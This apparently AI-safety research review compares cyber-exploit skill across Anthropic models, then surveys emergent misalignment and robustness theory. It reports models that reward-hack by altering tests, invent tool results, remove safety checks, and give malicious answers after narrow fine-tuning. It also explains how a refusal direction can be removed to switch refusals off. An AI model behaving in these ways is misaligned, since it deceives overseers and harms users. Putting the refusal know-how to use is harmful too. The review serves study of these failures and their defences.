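Anthropic also describes the Firefox result as showing that the models are nearly equal at finding flaws, but the test supplies the crashes, so the models don't have to find them. Partial credit means that the model got some way into an exploit. Of the attempts that got that far, Opus 4.8 turned 13% into full exploits, Opus 5 turned 60%, and Mythos 5 turned 98%. The models therefore differ largely in their ability to finish an exploit rather than start one.

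The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could reflect a special exploiting skill that only Mythos 5 has, or it could come from a small difference in reliability that compounds over many steps. If a Firefox exploit took ten equally hard steps, the overall success rates of 8.8%, 52.4% and 88.4% would correspond to success rates per step of about 78%, 94% and 99%. The five-point difference between the last two would be enough to produce the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Real exploits don't divide into ten equal steps, but mistakes still add up over any long task. A model that makes slightly more mistakes than another can look nearly as good at the short task of finding a flaw and much worse at the long task of exploiting it.

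### Other reasons why Opus 5 might lag

To measure the effect of leaving out cyber tasks, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the same base model, one with those tasks and one without, and keep the rest of the training the same. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 belong to different tiers and may differ in size, data, computing time and much of their post-training. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the missing cyber training explains part of the gap but suspects that size matters too. He thinks a larger model gains more on the most complex and dangerous tasks than on everyday ones.

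General benchmark scores somewhat support the idea that the omission mattered. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5, and sometimes ahead of it, on many tests outside cybersecurity. Mowshowitz cites a score of 162.1 for Opus 5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 161 for Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5. If exploit skill depended only on what this index measures, Opus 5 should have matched Mythos 5 on Firefox. The two models must therefore differ in something specific to exploits or to long and difficult tasks.

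But Anthropic's statements about its models make it doubtful that leaving out cyber training explains why Opus 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. R&D World reports that Mythos Preview built full exploits in 70.8% of its Firefox attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic says it trained neither model on security tasks. If that is right, the difference must come from size or some other part of training. If missing cyber training does explain the difference, then Mythos Preview probably had some, which is the rival explanation. Anthropic could reconcile its two statements by publishing more about what each model trained on. For instance, a broad collection of programming tasks could include security problems even if nobody intended to teach cyber skill.

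Independent testing also found a smaller gap than Anthropic's tests did. AISI tried early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and concluded that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview initially did so in 3 of 10, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder.

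Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 on a second network, which has basic security but no active defence. No earlier model had got that far, though the two Mythos models completed more steps on average. Only Mythos Preview has finished a third network, a simulated industrial control system, where Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5.

Perhaps Opus 5 did well because these networks contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and persistence helps more there than the ability to build a new exploit. That explanation fits the view that exploiting is a separate skill. It fits less well with Opus 5's result on CyScenarioBench, which also tests the planning of long operations, because Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 there. AISI also tested early versions of Opus 5, not the version that Anthropic released, and with only ten attempts per network, luck could have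 affected the results a lot.

Most of the other figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to present Opus 5 as safer than Mythos 5, since a model less capable of attacks needs fewer restrictions. Anthropic allowed every Opus 5 user to search source code for flaws, and Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5's filters trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic's incentive makes outside replication more valuable, though it doesn't make the figures wrong, and programs rather than people or models graded the ExploitBench exploits.

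### The gap closes

Opus 5 was well behind the strongest Mythos model in cyber skill, but Claude Opus 5.5 closed that gap two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Mythos 5.1 had built 245 full exploits in 250 Firefox attempts and 222 in 410 on ExploitBench, more than twice Opus 5's total.

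Opus 5.5's general ability rose at the same time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts it level with Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1. How the result bears on the claim depends on how Anthropic trained the model. If Anthropic again left out cyber tasks, general improvement was enough to produce the skill, and the omission only delayed it. If Anthropic put them back, the reversal is little evidence about entanglement and shows only that the omission didn't last. Mowshowitz predicted in July that staying at Opus size and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long", but the outcome confirms this only if Anthropic was still leaving that training out.

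For general release, Anthropic now relies more heavily on filters. Fable 5.1 is the clearest case, since it differs from Mythos 5.1 only in its safeguards. A detector monitors the model's internal activity, a second model checks whatever the detector flags, and on most interfaces Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the filters triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The filters also block some harmless work, which Anthropic accepts in exchange for a wider safety margin.

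The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Opus 5.5 has the same protective measures as Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8. So someone who asks Opus 5.5 for help with security will usually get an answer from Opus 4.8, a model from May, while Opus 5.5's own cyber skill remains in its weights. Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September, is the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards.

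## Why training one behaviour changes others

Developers train models to behave in certain ways, for instance by rewarding polite answers or teaching a model to decline some requests. The trained behaviour often appears in situations that the training never covered. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways.

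### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw that the user hadn't requested. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

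*Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When the questions contained cues from the training data, such as a code template, the rate rose to 65%. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba.

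The researchers trained other copies on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. In the second, the model learned to write the same flawed code, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the broad misalignment. It also mattered whether the request gave an innocent reason for the code.

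Dubiński and colleagues later qualified this result. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on the legitimate-purpose data and then put the standard questions inside a message about preparing class materials. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none without that message. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. In GPT-4o the effect was very small, at 0.3%. Including an innocent reason in the training data therefore greatly reduced the spread of misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 some of what remained appeared only when the questions came with that message.

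Training a model on wrong answers can cause misalignment, as training on insecure code does. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects other than coding, including health, law and car maintenance. All the datasets of wrong answers produced misalignment, while correct answers in the same subjects did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

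They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned even though it had no bad text to imitate, only scores for its own answers. This suggests that the model was already capable of the broad misalignment and the training only made it more likely.

These experiments mainly changed behaviour, not capability. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their insecure training answers, so the model already had that skill before fine-tuning.

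### Reward hacking

A developer can reward bad behaviour by accident, even though no company would deliberately train a commercial model on sabotaged code. This can happen through reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get the reward without doing the task. A programming model might alter the tests its code is supposed to pass.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the production reinforcement learning setting where the company trains its commercial models. Their models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering, learned to reward hack during training. The models then showed misalignment in both chat-like tests and agentic tests, where a model carries out a task by taking actions. The tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

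Dubiński and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. They report that this reduced misalignment to zero on the chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the original effect remained on some agentic tests. A model that had misbehaved in 20 of 100 agentic tasks before the safety training might still misbehave in 14 of them afterwards, and a developer who tested only conversations would not notice.

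Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect on other behaviour when models learned to cheat at programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated, such as by skipping tests or writing the expected results into the code. They also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which measures the share of malicious, illegal or unethical answers to 44 questions.

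More specific tests did reveal a change. Compared with otherwise similar models that hadn't learned to cheat, both cheating models more often claimed to have results from tools they couldn't use, and were more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The cheating version of GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, but the cheating version of o3-mini didn't. Learning to cheat on tests had made the models more likely to be dishonest and cut corners in other ways, but it hadn't led them to plan bank robberies.

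The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as "highly generalizable". The OpenAI results suggest this depends on what a researcher tests. The two companies also used different models and training tasks, so the choice of tests may not fully explain why their findings differ.

### Personas as an explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 2.1 million. People can often tell what a direction stands for by reading the passages on which it is most active. The autoencoder was trained on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text, so the fine-tuning on bad answers did not affect the dictionary.

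The researchers picked the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes. Ten directions had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on messages telling a chatbot to play a character who ignores its rules. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Some misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

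On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people in pretraining because that helps it predict their words. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to act like the characters who would write such code, so it also takes on their views on money, politics and the treatment of humans, even though the developer trained it only on the code.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this idea to post-training in general. They think post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model can simulate. On their view, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. They apply the same reasoning to a case that involves no malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, and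 both behaviours fit someone living in the nineteenth century.

A simplified calculation shows why the legitimate-purpose control could matter so much on this view. Suppose there are only two candidate characters, one helpful and one malicious, and the malicious one starts with a probability of 0.1%. Given an ordinary request, the malicious character inserts a security flaw half the time, and the helpful one does so by mistake 1% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. Its probability rises to about 5% after one example and 71% after two. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, and the example would hardly change the odds. Training could have a similar effect, although it doesn't literally calculate these probabilities.

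### The easier solution

A model can fit the insecure-code data by behaving badly in general or only when it writes code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is easier to learn and more stable, which they use to explain why the bad behaviour spreads. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues also found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in the model's activations, and that fine-tuning leads to the broad one by default.

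They could produce the effect with a very small change to the model. Normally a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The smallest version of their method left W alone and trained only two vectors, a and b, which change the output to

Wx + b(a · x)

The change can move the activations only along b, and a · x sets how far it moves them for each input. If moving along b makes the model malicious, a general solution only needs a · x to be clearly positive on most inputs. A narrow solution needs it to be clearly positive for programming requests and almost zero for everything else, which is a stricter condition.

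Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during fine-tuning. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This fits the idea that the general solution is the easy one, although another method might find solutions that this search missed.

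### Evidence that separates the explanations

The two explanations can both be true. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes that the general solution is easy because the model already has a representation of such characters, which training only has to strengthen. The paper identified this representation before any harmful fine-tuning and compared it with random ones of the same size. This is stronger evidence than finding a "villain" direction after harmful fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning might have created that direction.

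*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced the directions linked to emergent misalignment in four open-weight models back to a sample of one million web documents. The closest matches were stories of villains and domination. Strengthening single directions produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models, and changing the directions in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. These results favour the view that the misaligned behaviour draws on what models learn in pretraining.

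*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to erosion of the model's safety training. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation. They repeated their fine-tuning on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never been trained to refuse harmful requests and so had much less safety training to erode. It became about as misaligned as the standard model. Under reinforcement learning, however, helpful-only models became more misaligned than standard ones, so safety training may offer some protection there.

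*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that is harder for the persona account to explain. GPT-4.1 showed some emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but none after fine-tuning on popular tastes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still detected malice in the unpopular tastes. They may be right, but if even a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos can count as a sign of malice, the persona account can explain almost any result after the fact. To be useful, it has to predict which harmless-looking data will cause misalignment.

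Fine-tuning might blur the differences between characters instead of selecting a bad one. To test this, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires as before when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still became harmful, selecting a bad character would be enough to cause the effect without any blurring.

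*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the explanation contested, partly because different groups have used different models and training methods. I put more weight on the steering experiments than on the models' outputs mentioning a "bad boy", because the experiments change the supposed cause and show the result.

### Where the spread is weak

The size of the effect varies greatly with the training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, mild misalignment appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. With health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough. They also tried natural human errors, including vulnerable functions from public software and poor answers to mathematics questions, which caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The strongest results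 come from wrong answers deliberately generated with another model, which are unlike most mistakes in ordinary training data.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it much more brittle than earlier work had implied. Small changes to the training data greatly affected the results, and the paper found only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of misalignment. The way misalignment is scored also makes the results less certain. Another language model usually judges the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that these scores change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

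Dubiński and colleagues' 2026 experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, all released in 2024 or 2025. The experiments show the effect in more models, but they are weak evidence of how large it is in the much more capable systems of 2026.

### Diluting and retraining

If bad examples cause the problem, a developer might dilute them with good ones or add good ones afterwards. Adding them afterwards looked very effective at first. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code cut misalignment to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, although that version still wrote more insecure code. Training on good medical advice had apparently improved behaviour in other areas as easily as training on insecure code had worsened it.

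In *An Emergent Mirage*, models also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but the recovery came largely from a difference in the length of the answers. The quick recovery disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. A fair repetition of OpenAI's experiment would therefore have to control for length, although this result doesn't prove that the same thing happened there.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, either mixed with harmless conversations or followed by them. They then asked the standard questions both with no special instruction and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

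| Training data | Model | No special instruction | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, mixed | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, mixed | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, mixed | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

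Mixing harmless data into the training hid the misalignment unless the prompt contained a cue, in this case a resemblance to the insecure code examples. Even when 80% of the data was harmless, more than a fifth of GPT-4o's answers to such prompts were misaligned. The misalignment was also still broad, since the questions had nothing to do with programming. Training on harmless data afterwards worked far better. Dubiński and colleagues stress that some misalignment remained, but only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, so nearly all of it was gone, at least for this cue.

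The cue doesn't have to be technical. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about boredom on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes probably wouldn't think to ask about fishing.

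### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The developer includes this instruction during fine-tuning and removes it when people use the model. Tan and colleagues first demonstrated the method with mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

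The researchers think the instruction works because it makes the unwanted trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The loss on that answer falls from about 4.6 to 0.1, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. Consistent with this explanation, instructions that described the unwanted trait worked, while similar ones that didn't mention it failed.

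To counter emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning. This greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In each case, the models still learned the narrow habit and showed it without the instruction. The narrow and broad behaviours are therefore at least partly separable, even though ordinary fine-tuning produces them together.

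In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the same method on four other problems, including cheating on programming tests and agreeing with users who are wrong. In one experiment, they trained the small model Qwen 2 7B only on cheating solutions to programming problems. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before the training. It had apparently learned useful things from these examples, such as how to write valid code, without adopting the cheating.

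The side effects on other abilities were mostly small, but they were hard to predict:

- In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well. The same thing didn't happen in Qwen2.5-7B.
- Wichers and colleagues found that most instructions against flattery slightly reduced accuracy on the mathematics task in the training data, while accuracy on a different mathematics task rose.
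- Inoculating against a fault that the data didn't contain caused no significant loss on the main tasks, but it weakened instruction-following in a model trained on Reddit posts.
- Two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to. One of these, Qwen 2.5, also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds.

Small differences in the instruction's wording mattered too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". A developer also has to know what the unwanted behaviour is before training in order to write the instruction.

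Inoculation can also hide a behaviour until a cue in the prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 answers matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same format as those answers. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers put that instruction back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often led the model to call itself Hitler.

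These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers that the model being trained hadn't written. In Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, inoculation reduced the misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and the company has started using it to train Claude. The better result may be partly because Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, which included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both factors. When they put the training instruction back, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after learning from its own answers and 21.6% after learning from another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. However, Anthropic measured its reduction without the training instruction, so its figure doesn't cover misbehaviour that appears only with such a cue.

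### Persona vectors

A developer can also act on a trait's internal representation directly. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute one. Starting from a description of a trait, such as flattery, the developer collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The vector v is the difference between the two averages:

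v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

While the model writes, the developer replaces each activation h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. The developer can also track how far the activations lie along v for warning signs that training is changing the model's character. Wang and colleagues saw such a sign in the toxic persona direction they had found with the sparse autoencoder. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

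Steering can make the model incoherent if it pushes the activations too far. When Wang and colleagues looked for the strongest effect of each direction, they allowed up to 10% of the answers to be incoherent. That is reasonable for finding causes, but few companies would accept it in a product. Subtracting a single direction may also leave other faults in place. Strengthening the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a direction for sarcasm did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models had a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any one direction. Some of these directions also mix character with writing style, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, so subtracting a trait may change the model's tone too.

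Other researchers instead steer the model during training, adding the unwanted trait's vector while the model learns and removing it afterwards, for much the same reason that inoculation adds an instruction. Kaczér and colleagues compared this with other defences against emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that the best defence in that comparison was to mix in general examples that a well-behaved model would be likely to produce and a misaligned one wouldn't. But their own experiments show that mixing can leave a model misaligned when a cue is present.

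### Changing refusal

Refusal seems an especially easy behaviour to steer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers controlled it through a single direction in a middle layer of the model. The researchers found this direction much as one finds a persona vector, by comparing requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers. Adding the direction makes refusal more likely, and removing it makes the model comply. Anyone with the weights may therefore be able to switch refusals off.

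Training a model to stop refusing requests can also have a serious side effect. OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o for internal tests by leaving refusals out of the post-training data and then rewarding the model for answering every request. Wang and colleagues found that 7% of this model's answers on the misalignment test were misaligned, and about half of these recommended suicide to people who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. The researchers think this behaviour probably spread from the training to answer dangerous requests.

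Further fine-tuning made the misalignment worse, even when the new data was harmless. Some datasets of ordinary human writing raised the misalignment score to as much as three times its previous level, while the model remained coherent. The score rose only in areas where the model already had problems. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which standard models refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following examples, none of which were about refusal.

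## Whether robust performance requires broad knowledge

A developer who managed to train an assistant in only one skill would still want it to work in conditions its training didn't cover. A coding assistant, for example, may have to handle unfamiliar programming languages, misleading comments and people who try to trick it. If that takes broad knowledge, making the assistant robust will also give it unwanted abilities, however narrow the developer's aim. Several mathematical results bear on this question, and they support different answers.

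### What an agent must learn to cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well enough under many changes to its environment must have learned a model of that environment. In their set-up, the environment is a set of variables, some of which cause others. The agent sees some of them and makes one decision, and a utility function gives a number for how well the decision turned out. The agent's regret is what it loses by not being perfect:

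δ = expected utility of the best decision rule − expected utility of the agent's rule

A shift is either a change to the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value, or a random choice between several such changes. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environmental variables that affect its utility. It also assumes that no single decision is best in every version of the environment. If one were, an agent could always make that decision without knowing anything.

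If the agent has no regret under any shift of this kind, its decisions are enough to work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that affect the utility. If it has a small regret of up to δ, errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction can miss weak causal links. The theorem covers almost all environments that meet the assumptions, except those where the probabilities and utilities happen to be finely tuned.

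The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a program manages a server and has to decide whether to restart it. A restart is worth 1 if the server has a certain fault and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving the server alone is worth 0. An observer knows these values and wants to find out how often an update leads to the fault, but can only watch the program's decisions.

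The program restarts the server when the observer installs the update and leaves it alone when the observer rules out the fault. The observer now announces that it will either install the update, with probability q, or rule out the fault, with probability 1 − q, and raises q from 0. A program with no regret switches to restarting when both decisions are equally good. Suppose this happens at q = 0.625, and let g be the average gain from restarting after an update. Then 0.625g − 0.375 = 0, so g is 0.6. Restarting gains 1 if there is a fault and loses 1 if there isn't, so a fault rate of f gives an average gain of f − (1 − f), and f must be 0.8. The observer can then remove the update and find the fault rate without it in the same way. If the two rates differ, the update affects whether the fault occurs.

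A program with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, so the observer would learn only that the fault rate is between 0.76 and 0.84. The full proof extends this method to every variable that affects the utility, including those the agent never sees.

A learner can tell from records of updates and faults that the two go together, but in general it can't tell which causes the other without data from changed conditions or some additional assumption. A developer who trains only on one fixed set of conditions therefore can't count on getting this kind of robustness.

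### What an agent must learn to pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about new goals in an unchanged environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. A goal can consist of several steps in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of steps is its depth. Here δ is a relative failure rate. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

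A world model in this sense is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to extract such estimates from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.8 and the agent has a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.084. If it has the same failure rate on goals of up to 501 steps, the error is at most 0.027. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model.

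The extraction again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.7. It has to press ten times, and it can choose whether success means the door opening at most r times or more than r times. When r is 6, the best robot chooses "more than 6", which has a probability of 0.65. When r is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a probability of 0.62. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the probability of a press opening the door is between about 0.64 and 0.74, and more presses narrow the range.

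An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action is exempt. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind reveal nothing useful about P. So a system could be capable without a world model, but only at tasks that don't require long plans.

Real agents do well at some goals and fail completely at others, so they don't satisfy the theorem's condition. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every goal depth tested. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

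Both theorems apply to simplified settings, but later work has relaxed some of the restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result about goals to agents that see only part of their environment. Another paper, listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result about shifts to agents whose decisions alter the environment.

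### Why a world model is not yet an unwanted capability

These theorems seem to favour the claim that robust systems come with unwanted capabilities. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their main result, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function over the same environment. The program that looks after the server could, in principle, use its knowledge of what causes faults to cause them. Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, so an agent that learns to pursue these has enough information, in principle, to pursue any other goal in that environment.

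The theorems show that the information is present in the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues state that the theorems don't show whether the agent uses it to plan. An agent with an accurate model of a server might still be unable to attack it, because it has never learned to search for a harmful sequence of actions. Someone could extract the model and connect it to a planning program, but they would be adding the search ability that the agent lacked.

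The required knowledge is also limited to what matters for the task. The server program has to learn what affects the server, but neither theorem requires it to know any biology. Even within the task, rare events can be missing from the agent's model. For an event with probability P = 0.001, with the same 51 steps and 10% failure rate, the permitted error is about 0.007, nearly seven times the probability, so the model could give the event a probability of zero. A competent agent might therefore lack a dangerous ability that relies on rare events, unless the developer demands success in exactly those cases.

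For dual-use skills, how much the assistant must know depends mainly on what the developer demands. If the shop's website has to stay safe whatever visitors type, malicious input is one of the changes the assistant must handle, so it needs the part of an attacker's knowledge that concerns such input. It doesn't need the rest, such as how to stay unnoticed afterwards. The theorems therefore support the view that an assistant that robustly repairs a flaw must understand how to trigger it, but they give no reason to expect it to know everything an attacker does.

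### Robustness and the size of a network

A different theorem concerns how many weights a network needs. Suppose a network has to fit n data points, each with an input of d numbers and a noisy label. About n weights are usually enough, just as n unknowns are usually enough to solve n equations. But the resulting function may be very jagged, so that a tiny change to the input greatly changes the output. The Lipschitz constant L measures this as the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it.

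Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network with p weights that fits the data below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and ε is how far the network's average squared error lies below it. To keep L at a small constant, the network needs about nd weights, which is d times as many as it needs to fit the points at all.

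The MNIST collection has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Fitting them takes about 60,000 weights, while fitting them smoothly takes about 60,000 × 784, or 47 million. If we ignore constant factors, a network with only 60,000 weights would have a Lipschitz constant of at least √784, or 28. With 470,000 weights, the minimum would be 10.

The proof uses the fact that, for many common distributions of high-dimensional inputs, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, a property related to isoperimetry. Any one such function is therefore very unlikely to match n random labels, half of them +1 and half −1. The probability is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so the probability that any of them matches is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This bound is tiny unless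 p is at least about nd/L², the number of weights the law requires.

Bubeck and Sellke call their application to real images "highly speculative". Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law would require about 1 to 10 million weights instead of 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke compare this estimate with earlier experiments on networks trained to resist small changes to MNIST images. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 weights, and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law's estimate overlaps the upper part of this range of sizes. The classical rule of one weight per data point gives 60,000, which is below the whole range but closer than the law's estimate to the size at which accuracy jumped.

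For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning suggests that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion weights. Networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion at the time, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because nobody had trained a large enough network.

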